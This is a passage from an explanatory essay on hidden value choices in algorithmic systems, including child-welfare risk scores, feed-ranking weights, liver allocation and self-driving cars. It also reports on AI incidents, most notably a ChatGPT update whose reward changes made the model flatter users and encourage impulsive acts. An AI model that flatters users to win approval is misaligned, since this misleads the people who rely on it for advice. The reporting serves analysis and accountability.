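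One of their examples is a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report to the county names the five-year-old as the alleged victim. The software could present this family in at least four ways:

| Display | What the screener would see |
| --- | --- |
| Every child's score | 5, 10 and 18 |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 |
| The highest score | 18 |
| The label under the county's rule | High risk |

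The model's predictions are the same in every row. Under the county's rule, the default is to investigate because of a prediction about a child who isn't the alleged victim. If the 15-year-old's score fell to 17, the screener would see that number and get no recommendation.

The county considered every child because screeners had to assess all of them even before the tool existed, and because staff said that recording one child as the victim was somewhat arbitrary. These are good reasons not to show only the five-year-old's score, but they don't explain why the display should hide the other two scores. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a similar tool elsewhere that lists every child's score and displays the highest most prominently.

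### What the auditors found

With individual scores, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. When the auditors applied the county's household rule to the old records, it labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of others. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if at least one person on the referral was Black. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so family size doesn't explain the gap.

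Real referrals show a similar pattern. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) examined records from August 2016 to May 2018, when the county used version 1. The tool marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for mandatory investigation, though a supervisor could override this.

The auditors then retrained the model without juvenile probation records. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home scores higher than a randomly chosen child who wasn't. A coin flip would give 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so the model ranked two fewer pairs correctly out of every 1,000. Juvenile probation records were present for 27% of Black households and 9% of others, and dropping them from the model cut the share of these households labelled high risk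 by over 10%. The choice to include the records therefore passes the cost test and the difference test, and is a clear case of model multiplicity.

Some variables record whether someone has *ever* been in jail, on probation or eligible for certain benefits, a history that person cannot change. Removing all of these variables also gave an AUC of 0.737. In referrals with at least five individual records, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, so these variables explain only a small part of the gap.

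Mental health records can also raise a family's score above the threshold. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with the county's behavioral health services. Scores were up to three points higher when there was such a history, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. Parents who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in these records.

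### The "rather arbitrary" threshold

Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes how the developers of version 1 narrowed more than 800 variables to 112. They first dropped every variable with a t-ratio (the size of an estimated effect divided by its uncertainty) below 1.6. They then re-estimated the model on 50 random samples of the data and kept variables with t-ratios above 2.2. In footnotes, they call both cutoffs "rather arbitrary" and say they chose them by experimenting with higher and lower values.

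The auditors point out that these cutoffs could have determined whether a family's psychiatric diagnoses or benefit history counted against it. This is plausible, but they didn't have version 1's training data, so they couldn't rerun the selection with other cutoffs, such as 1.5 and 2.1. It is still unknown whether different cutoffs would have changed who was investigated. The developers deserve some credit for disclosing that the cutoffs were arbitrary, because nobody would otherwise have known to question them.

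Version 2 replaced the cutoffs with LASSO, a method that penalizes the model for using many variables. The developers chose the strongest penalty that kept the AUC within one standard error of the best. This rule is common and easier to defend than the cutoffs, but it still treats small differences in AUC as unimportant and selects the simplest model within that range. The developers could instead have used that range to reduce racial gaps.

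### Did the tool make things worse?

The auditors twice asked the county to comment on the audit before publication, but it did not. It also did not answer detailed questions about such criticisms, according to an Associated Press story carried by KTVZ. In a general defense it has published, the county says that the tool reduced racial disparities and that people make the final decisions.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides the best evidence for the first claim. Two of its three authors helped build the tool, but the study is peer-reviewed and has a reasonable design. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation for referrals involving Black children than for those involving white children. Afterward, that gap fell by 3.3 points.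 The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals, the researchers also used abuse referrals as a comparison group, since the county has to investigate those whatever the tool predicts.

These findings are compatible with the audit because the auditors compared Black and other households under the same tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with unaided human judgment. A tool can label Black families high risk more often and still produce a smaller gap than screeners did without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the improvement was concentrated among high-risk referrals, where the default favors investigation. This suggests that the threshold of 18 matters, but not that 18 is the best value or that a model without probation records would have done worse.

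Deciding what counts as an error is harder. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives and false negatives fell for both groups, but they define errors by whether the county later removed the child. Removal depends partly on decisions by the same agency, and the tool can influence it by affecting which homes investigators visit. The county says on its web page that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", although the developers trained the model to predict removal.

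Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the score to hospital records to check it against a more objective measure. The odds of a hospital or emergency visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals (1.41 times for Black children and 1.89 times for other children). So children labeled high-risk do get hurt more often, but the label is less informative about Black children, who receive it more often.

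The auditors also noticed that the developers measured accuracy for individual children, while screeners see one result for each household. When the auditors measured by household, the tool sometimes had a lower AUC and more false positives. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that the original figure for version 1 was too high, because siblings could be split between the training and test data.

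### When the tool showed the wrong scores

A software error after the launch made it possible to test the county's second claim, that people make the decisions. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated scores from false information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals. Most of the scores screeners saw were right or nearly right.

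Screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% if the correct score was higher than the one shown, and in about 30% otherwise. They were less successful at catching scores that were too high. When the software wrongly marked a case for mandatory investigation, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases marked this way. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, so the 57% doesn't show how many were investigated because of the fault.

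De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners did well because they could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who joined later might rely on the tool more. Version 1 showed screeners a number alongside the mandatory label. In version 2, the high-risk label replaces the number, so an error that turns a 10 into an 18 may now be harder to spot.

This fault was a bug, since the county had never decided to count missing data as zero. The researchers could study it only because the county told them about it and shared its records.

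### Where the tool stands now

At the end of October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. The auditors believed several of the choices they criticized had carried over to version 3, but lacked the data to test this.

The US Justice Department has looked at the use of disability data. Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that the department's civil rights lawyers had urged people to file complaints. The county replied that the data help to predict removals and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reported that Robin Frank, a lawyer for one family, said the department had opened an investigation. The department declined to comment.

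Frank also said a caseworker told the family the machine had labelled them high risk. The county says neither investigators nor caseworkers see the score after the screening decision. Auditors might be able to settle this disagreement with a log of who opened each score, but not with weights and old referral records.

The federal government now encourages similar tools. ACF, which funds state child welfare programs, argues in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that such tools are more accurate than the manual checklists most agencies use. In June, Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reported that $6 million was available for pilots. The choice of how to combine siblings' scores may therefore soon affect families in many more places.

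### Facebook's points for reactions

The Allegheny audit relied on the county's cooperation. The public learned about Facebook's settings because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents.

Facebook ranks posts partly by predicting how a user will respond and giving each kind of response a number of points. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported that, from 2017, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" counted five times as much as a like. The company thought posts with many reactions kept people more engaged. A staff member warned that favoring controversial posts could encourage spam and abuse.

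In 2018, Facebook lowered the weight of an angry reaction to four likes. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight of all emoji reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and that September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

Angry reactions were always a small share of the total. In 2020, users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have been worth only about 2 billion points. The weight still mattered because angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts and could lift them far above posts that people only liked.

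According to the leaked documents, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content after Facebook set the weight to zero, and their activity on the platform didn't fall, so the old weight had no visible benefit by the company's own measure. This is strong evidence because it comes from people who could change the live system. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison, and the documents may leave out studies that found the opposite.

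### X's ranking code

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Its model predicted the probability that a user would respond to a post in various ways. The software multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. The accompanying documentation listed the weights as of April 2023, including these:

| Predicted response | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 |
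| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as blocking the author | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friendly post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The post's score from these two responses is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12. A provocative post with a 2% chance of each response scores 0.28 and ranks higher. But if there is a 0.1% chance that the user will report the provocative post, its score falls by 0.37, to below zero.

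According to the documentation, X's engineers first set the weights so that each kind of response contributed about equally to the average score. Rare responses therefore needed large weights, just as the safety reward with a small spread needed a weight of 20, so the weights don't show that X considered one report as bad as 738 likes are good. The engineers later adjusted the weights to improve the company's performance measures, but the published files don't record which adjustments they made or why.

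By default, the 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for other users. This was much easier to recognize as a business decision than a weight of 13.5, and anyone who could read the code could object to it.

Outsiders still couldn't reproduce a real feed from the release, because it lacked the trained model and the user data, and the live service could override the published defaults. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues instead compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for real users in early 2023 with those users' chronological feeds. The algorithm amplified posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The comparison covers the whole ranking system, so it can't show how much any one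 weight contributed.

In January 2026, X published the code of a replacement ranking system built on the design of Grok, xAI's language model. The new code again adds up weighted predictions of how users will respond to a post. It names those responses, and according to the documentation, likes and reposts raise a post's score while blocks and reports lower it. But X left out the file that contains the weights, citing security, so the newer release reveals less than the older one about which values take priority. Readers can see that both replies and reports count, but they can't calculate which of the two posts in the example would come first.

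### Meta's threshold for hiding comments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to estimate how likely a comment is to be hostile, and hides the comment if the estimate is high enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023, in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories*, that Meta normally required 80% confidence. The newspaper said that after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

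If the software's confidence is a calibrated probability, the formula for the fraud threshold implies that Meta at first treated a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed hostile one, and later as a third as bad. About 75 of every 100 comments just above the new threshold would then be harmless. Meta hasn't published the calibration, so the real numbers could be quite different.

That October, Meta publicly denied deliberately suppressing anyone's voice. It said it applied its policies equally around the world, had taken temporary measures in response to the conflict, and could make mistakes, which users could appeal. A company can apply the same written policy everywhere and still require less evidence to act on a comment in one place than in another. People in the Palestinian territories would then lose more harmless comments even though the definition of a hostile comment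 hadn't changed.

Meta had a serious reason to act, since hateful comments had increased sharply and missing them could also hurt people. In December 2023, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, confirmed that the company had lowered thresholds for several kinds of content and had not yet restored the earlier levels.

The reporters relied on internal information and the Board could question Meta directly, but neither published how many comments the lower threshold hid or how many of those were harmless. Without those figures, it's impossible to tell whether the 25% threshold was a proportionate response.

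In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require much more confidence before removing posts, because its systems had been making too many mistakes. By presenting this as a decision in favor of free expression, the company openly treated a confidence threshold as a question of values, although it still didn't publish the thresholds it used.

### The five-year limit in liver allocation

In the UK, part of the formula that helps decide who gets a donated liver is a limit on how far into the future it looks. Since 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has used a transplant benefit score to rank most adults with chronic liver disease when a liver becomes available. The score is roughly

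predicted survival with the transplant − predicted survival without it,

counting only the first five years. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live three more years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 60-year-old would live a year and a half without one and 15 with one. The ranking depends on how many years count:

| Years counted | Benefit to the 30-year-old | Benefit to the 60-year-old |
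| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 8.5 years |
| 20 | 17 years | 13.5 years |
| No limit | 32 years | 13.5 years |

A five-year limit gives the younger patient no credit for the 30 years after that. It works like reward clipping in Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost counted no more than a pellet. Doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't change the order of these two patients, because both would survive that long with a transplant.

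*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), by Attia and colleagues, tested the formula on 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit. Older and younger patients had equally severe disease by the standard measures, but their scores were very different:

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
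| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Five years is 1,826 days, so both groups come close to the maximum with a transplant. Nearly all the difference in the score comes from the prediction that older patients will die sooner without one. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues found a less absolute pattern. Many younger patients had to have very urgent disease before their score made an offer likely, while some older patients could reach that score with disease too mild to qualify for the waiting list.

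*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the five-year limit as a main reason younger people do badly. The figures from Scotland suggest it is only part of the explanation. If the formula overestimates how long young patients live without a transplant, extending the limit would not correct that error. Attia and colleagues warn that the data on people waiting for a liver may be biased, partly because follow-up is limited.

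NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defends it by its results. Its staff reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that fewer people died on the waiting list after the change. Saving the people who would die soonest is a respectable aim, and five-year predictions are more reliable than 30-year ones. But waiting-list deaths don't measure the years of life the scheme gains or loses after year five, which the limit also leaves out.

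The health service publishes the formula and its coefficients, so anyone with suitable patient data can calculate the scores without a leak. Attia and colleagues modelled scores rather than following actual offers, so their study can't show how many younger patients died because a liver went to someone else. Finding that number would require national records of every offer and a simulation of who would have received each liver under a different limit.

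## Incident reports from AI developers and safety regulators

People who write incident reports work back from a failure to its cause, rather than searching a system for settings that matter, as auditors do. They often have evidence that auditors lack, such as training records or a crashed car's sensor data. But in most of the cases below, the company responsible wrote the explanation itself or supplied the data for it.

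### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy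 (telling people what they want to hear).

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer. The candid answer still scores 0.6 points higher with any one of the changes, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher with all three.

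OpenAI published neither the weights of its rewards nor how much each reward varied between answers. A reward's influence depends on both, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs-up/thumbs-down reward was large or whether the primary reward had previously only narrowly outweighed opposing influences.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a good result on that measure was expected and was poor evidence that the answers were good for people.

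Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

Whether the new reward passes the cost test depends on the measure of success. Judged by the user tests, leaving it out might have made the model less popular. Judged by OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, the old version was better, and the company went back to it within days. The reward more clearly passes the difference test, because it shifted the balance from candor toward approval, and people who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice probably had the most to lose. On the record test, staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI doesn't describe any decision that approval should count for more. It did knowingly decide to trust the user tests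 over the testers' unease.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It did not promise to publish reward weights.

### Where the goblins came from

The second OpenAI case is much less serious, but there is better evidence about its cause. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

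OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to Nerdy, one of the personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

Those figures alone couldn't show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy personality came with an instruction to use playful language, which might have been enough to make the model mention goblins. OpenAI looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward for being suitably nerdy stood out because it gave higher scores to the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets.

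Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks happen both to prompt mentions of goblins and to earn high scores. The answers that mentioned creatures may still have been more playful in other ways and earned their scores for that, but either way the reward made goblins more likely. OpenAI doesn't report how large the score differences were.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. If they doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 Nerdy responses, for example, they also roughly doubled from 1 to 2 per 10,000 elsewhere. OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop helped the habit spread:

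1. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins.
2. The model mentioned goblins more often.
3. OpenAI used some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
4. The model learned the habit from those examples too.

The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training examples, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it also told the model in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning goblins.

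The goblin reward fails the difference test because mentioning goblins in metaphors doesn't harm anyone or put one value above another. It fails even though OpenAI could easily have done without the reward and didn't know what it was rewarding.

This harmless case is useful because mentions of goblins are easy to count, and there is no good reason for them to become more common in answers about tax or gardening. If a reward for one personality had instead trained the model to sound more certain than it should, the habit could have spread in the same way to users who never chose that personality. It would have been far harder to detect, because some answers ought to sound certain. OpenAI's investigation shows that restricting a reward to 2.5% of responses doesn't confine its effects to those responses, though it doesn't show that this has happened with any trait that matters.

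### Claude Code's default effort

In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a month of complaints that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had gotten worse. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the decline to three separate changes.

The first change was to the default for Claude Code's effort setting, which determines how long the model thinks. In February the default for a new model, Opus 4.6, was "high", and some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to "medium". In its tests, this setting was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It also let people do more before reaching their usage limits. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.

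This setting passes the cost test and the difference test. It made help faster for people with simple tasks but worse for people with hard ones. But it wasn't hidden, because Anthropic explained its reasons in a message inside the product. The company later judged the trade-off to be wrong.

Anthropic later added start-up notices and a more visible menu for changing the effort setting, but most users still kept "medium". They may have been happy with it, or they may have dismissed the notices without reading them. The company gave more weight to the people who complained, who may not have been typical, than to the majority who stayed silent. That seems defensible only if the complaints were really about effort, which isn't certain.

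The uncertainty comes from a bug in the second change. On March 26 Anthropic tried to reduce computing costs by deleting the model's old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. From March 26 to April 7, a user who found Claude Code less intelligent could have been noticing the lower effort, the missing reasoning or both.

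In the third change, on April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The limits were meant to make Opus 4.7, a wordy new model, more concise. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions one line at a time to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on April 20.

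With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but a drop in two models is less likely to be a coincidence. Anthropic knowingly traded detail for brevity, but it didn't know that this also reduced coding quality, so nobody had weighed that loss. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence.

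### A flipped minus sign

Some settings, such as the sign of a reward, involve no trade-off. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained GPT-2, a small language model, on people's ratings of its writing. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so an output that should have scored +2 scored −2, and training favored whatever people would rate worst. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, according to a video about the incident by someone using the pen name Writer. The text was still fluent because training continued to keep the model close to ordinary language.

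This was a bug, not a trade-off, because the researchers had already decided which outputs they wanted and the program optimized for the opposite. It also fails the cost test, since the flipped version was far worse by the developers' own measure.

The same project had a subtler problem that no correction to the code could fix. According to OpenAI's post about the work, the people comparing summaries wanted to work quickly, and could do that by picking whichever summary copied from the original text. The researchers disagreed with those choices. The reward code worked as programmed, but the ratings measured something other than the quality the designers had in mind, much as thumbs-ups did in 2025.

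### One second before braking

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman walking her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* documents the car's settings in unusual detail.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking of more than 7 m/s², or a change in braking of more than 5 m/s³ (the rate of change is called jerk). It then followed these steps:

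1. For one second, it held back any planned braking. During this time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over.
2. If it could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If it couldn't, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. It didn't brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Uber said it had introduced the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist, which could have made the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Such sudden moves are dangerous, and in 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the Uber car, although the NTSB doesn't link these to sudden braking. Like a high threshold, the delay reduced false alarms but slowed the response to real emergencies.

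The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using the record of her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph. The one-second delay left 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

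The other settings mattered at least as much as the one-second delay. Without the delay, the car would have gone straight to step 3, so it would have sounded the alarm a second earlier and slowed gently. Even if Uber had also allowed hard braking in step 3, the old jerk limit would have made the braking build up slowly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, or at 20 to 25 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later.

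After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and made the software keep an object's movement history when it reclassified the object. Uber told the NTSB that, in a simulation with these and other changes, the car recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This suggests that earlier recognition would have helped her much more than faster braking.

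According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and found that the rule against hard braking in unavoidable crashes had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

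The evidence for the cost test is incomplete. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and the delay may have been more useful at 45 mph. The result of the difference test is clear, because these settings protected the car's occupants and the drivers behind it while putting people in front of it at greater risk. On the record test, Uber could tell investigators why the delay existed, so somebody had thought about false alarms. But the people crossing the road in Tempe had no way of knowing about the delay, which makes it an undisclosed trade-off.

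### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla gave some drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The limit may have been chosen in metric units, since 5.6 mph is about 9 km/h. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions: the driver had enabled the function, the car had a clear enough view, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Motor Authority adds that drivers had to choose a mode called "Assertive".

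In January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, Tesla agreed to disable the function in 53,822 cars. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear. But Tesla called the function a safety defect in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*.

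Musk's argument is reasonable as long as the software detects everyone. But a full stop is most useful when the software has missed someone, because it gives the driver and the person crossing more time to react. Uber's car tracked a woman for over five seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian. Judging Tesla's rule requires knowing how often its software missed people at intersections like these, and the recall report doesn't give that figure.

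The software did what Tesla had designed it to do, although its behavior counts as a defect under recall law. The choice passes the cost test because stopping fully takes little time, and the difference test because the driver saved that time while other people bore some of the risk. It largely fails the record test because Tesla had written down the conditions and put the choice in a menu where drivers could see it, although pedestrians had no say in it.

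### Driving styles since the recall

The argument over how closely a self-driving car should follow traffic law continued after the 2022 recall. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because the software didn't always stop completely or follow speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). The 2023 recall doesn't mean Tesla had brought back the rolling-stop setting.

In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about a new driving mode called Mad Max. Tesla claimed that the mode offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than another profile, Hurry (Engadget, *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*). Some drivers said on social media that it could exceed speed limits. NHTSA said that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law (Claims Journal, 2025).

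Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a larger investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million Teslas. It focuses on cars that went through red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic, rather than on driving styles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries.

In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for 33 items of information about each incident. These included the software version and the timing of any warnings, but not which driving profile the driver had selected. The vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested might contain it. Tesla also had to explain every software change related to the suspected defect and assess how the change affected safety, or risk a fine of up to $27,874 a day. A full answer would satisfy the record test for those changes only.

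NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a newer complaint, a petition received in September 2026 alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition involves about 1,000 vehicles, and the petitioner supplied three links to videos. NHTSA has made no finding and is still deciding whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, Tesla couldn't easily blame a driver for choosing an aggressive profile, because a taxi passenger doesn't choose how the car drives.

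### How far to trust a company's own explanation

Undoing a change gives good evidence of its effects only if the company undoes one thing at a time. OpenAI restored the entire earlier ChatGPT model, so the rollback can't show how much of the flattery came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Anthropic's test of the word limits is more specific because the company removed single lines and measured the result.

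A company's admissions are usually more credible than its reassurances. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that it had overruled its testers' doubts. Readers can't check Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, and the value of Tesla's statement that it knew of no collisions depended on how thoroughly it had looked for them. The NTSB's account of the Uber crash is more independent, but Uber provided the data summary and ran the simulation. The group responsible for the automation report also included one employee each from Uber and Volvo, which built the car.

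Later events can also test an explanation. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled its software because its cars could pass school buses displaying flashing red lights or stop signs. It said it had finished updating all the affected cars the month before. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles and said that most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Either Waymo had misunderstood the cause or its remedy was incomplete.

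Incident reports also can't show how common hidden value choices are, because someone has to notice a problem before anyone investigates it. Millions of people could see ChatGPT's flattery, and programmers who use Claude Code every day noticed when it got worse. If a setting slightly lowers the quality of answers for a small group of users, they may have nothing to compare their answers with, and their complaints may be too few to stand out.

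## Technical methods for finding the settings that matter

Incident reports cover only problems that somebody noticed. Anyone who can run a system can look for value-laden settings before complaints arise, by changing the settings and measuring who gains and who loses.

### An audit procedure

The benefits office in the fraud example could audit its software in five steps:

1. List every setting, including defaults that nobody chose.
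2. For each setting, find the alternatives that a competent developer could defend.
3. Run the system with those alternatives, retraining the model if the setting affects training.
4. Measure how many honest claimants each version suspends in each group and how much fraud it misses, as well as its average accuracy.
5. Rank the settings by how much they change these results.

Listing the settings is the hardest part, because a default may not appear anywhere in the office's own code. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) sorts the choices to look for into data selection, data preparation, modeling, the use of the finished scores, and evaluation. Choices that are easy to overlook include taking the logarithm of people's incomes out of habit and moving a cutoff because the budget changed. The list should also include sorting routines, clipping limits and number formats.

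Before comparing alternative settings, the office needs to know how much its results vary by chance. Suppose it retrains the model several times with the same settings but different random seeds, and the gap in wrongful suspension rates between men and women ranges from 2 to 4 percentage points. A gap of 3.5 points under an alternative setting is within that range, so it isn't evidence that the setting matters, whereas a consistent gap of 9 points would be.

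Settings that change the gap a lot and accuracy very little should rank highest, since they pass both the cost test and the difference test.

### Multiverse analysis

The most thorough way to do the third step is a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of settings. Sara Steegen and co-authors introduced the method in psychology in 2016, when many published findings were failing to replicate. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, a doctoral thesis (Simson, 2026), describes an example of the problem. Seventy-three research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Of their 1,253 statistical models, 25.4% showed a significant negative effect, 16.9% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect.

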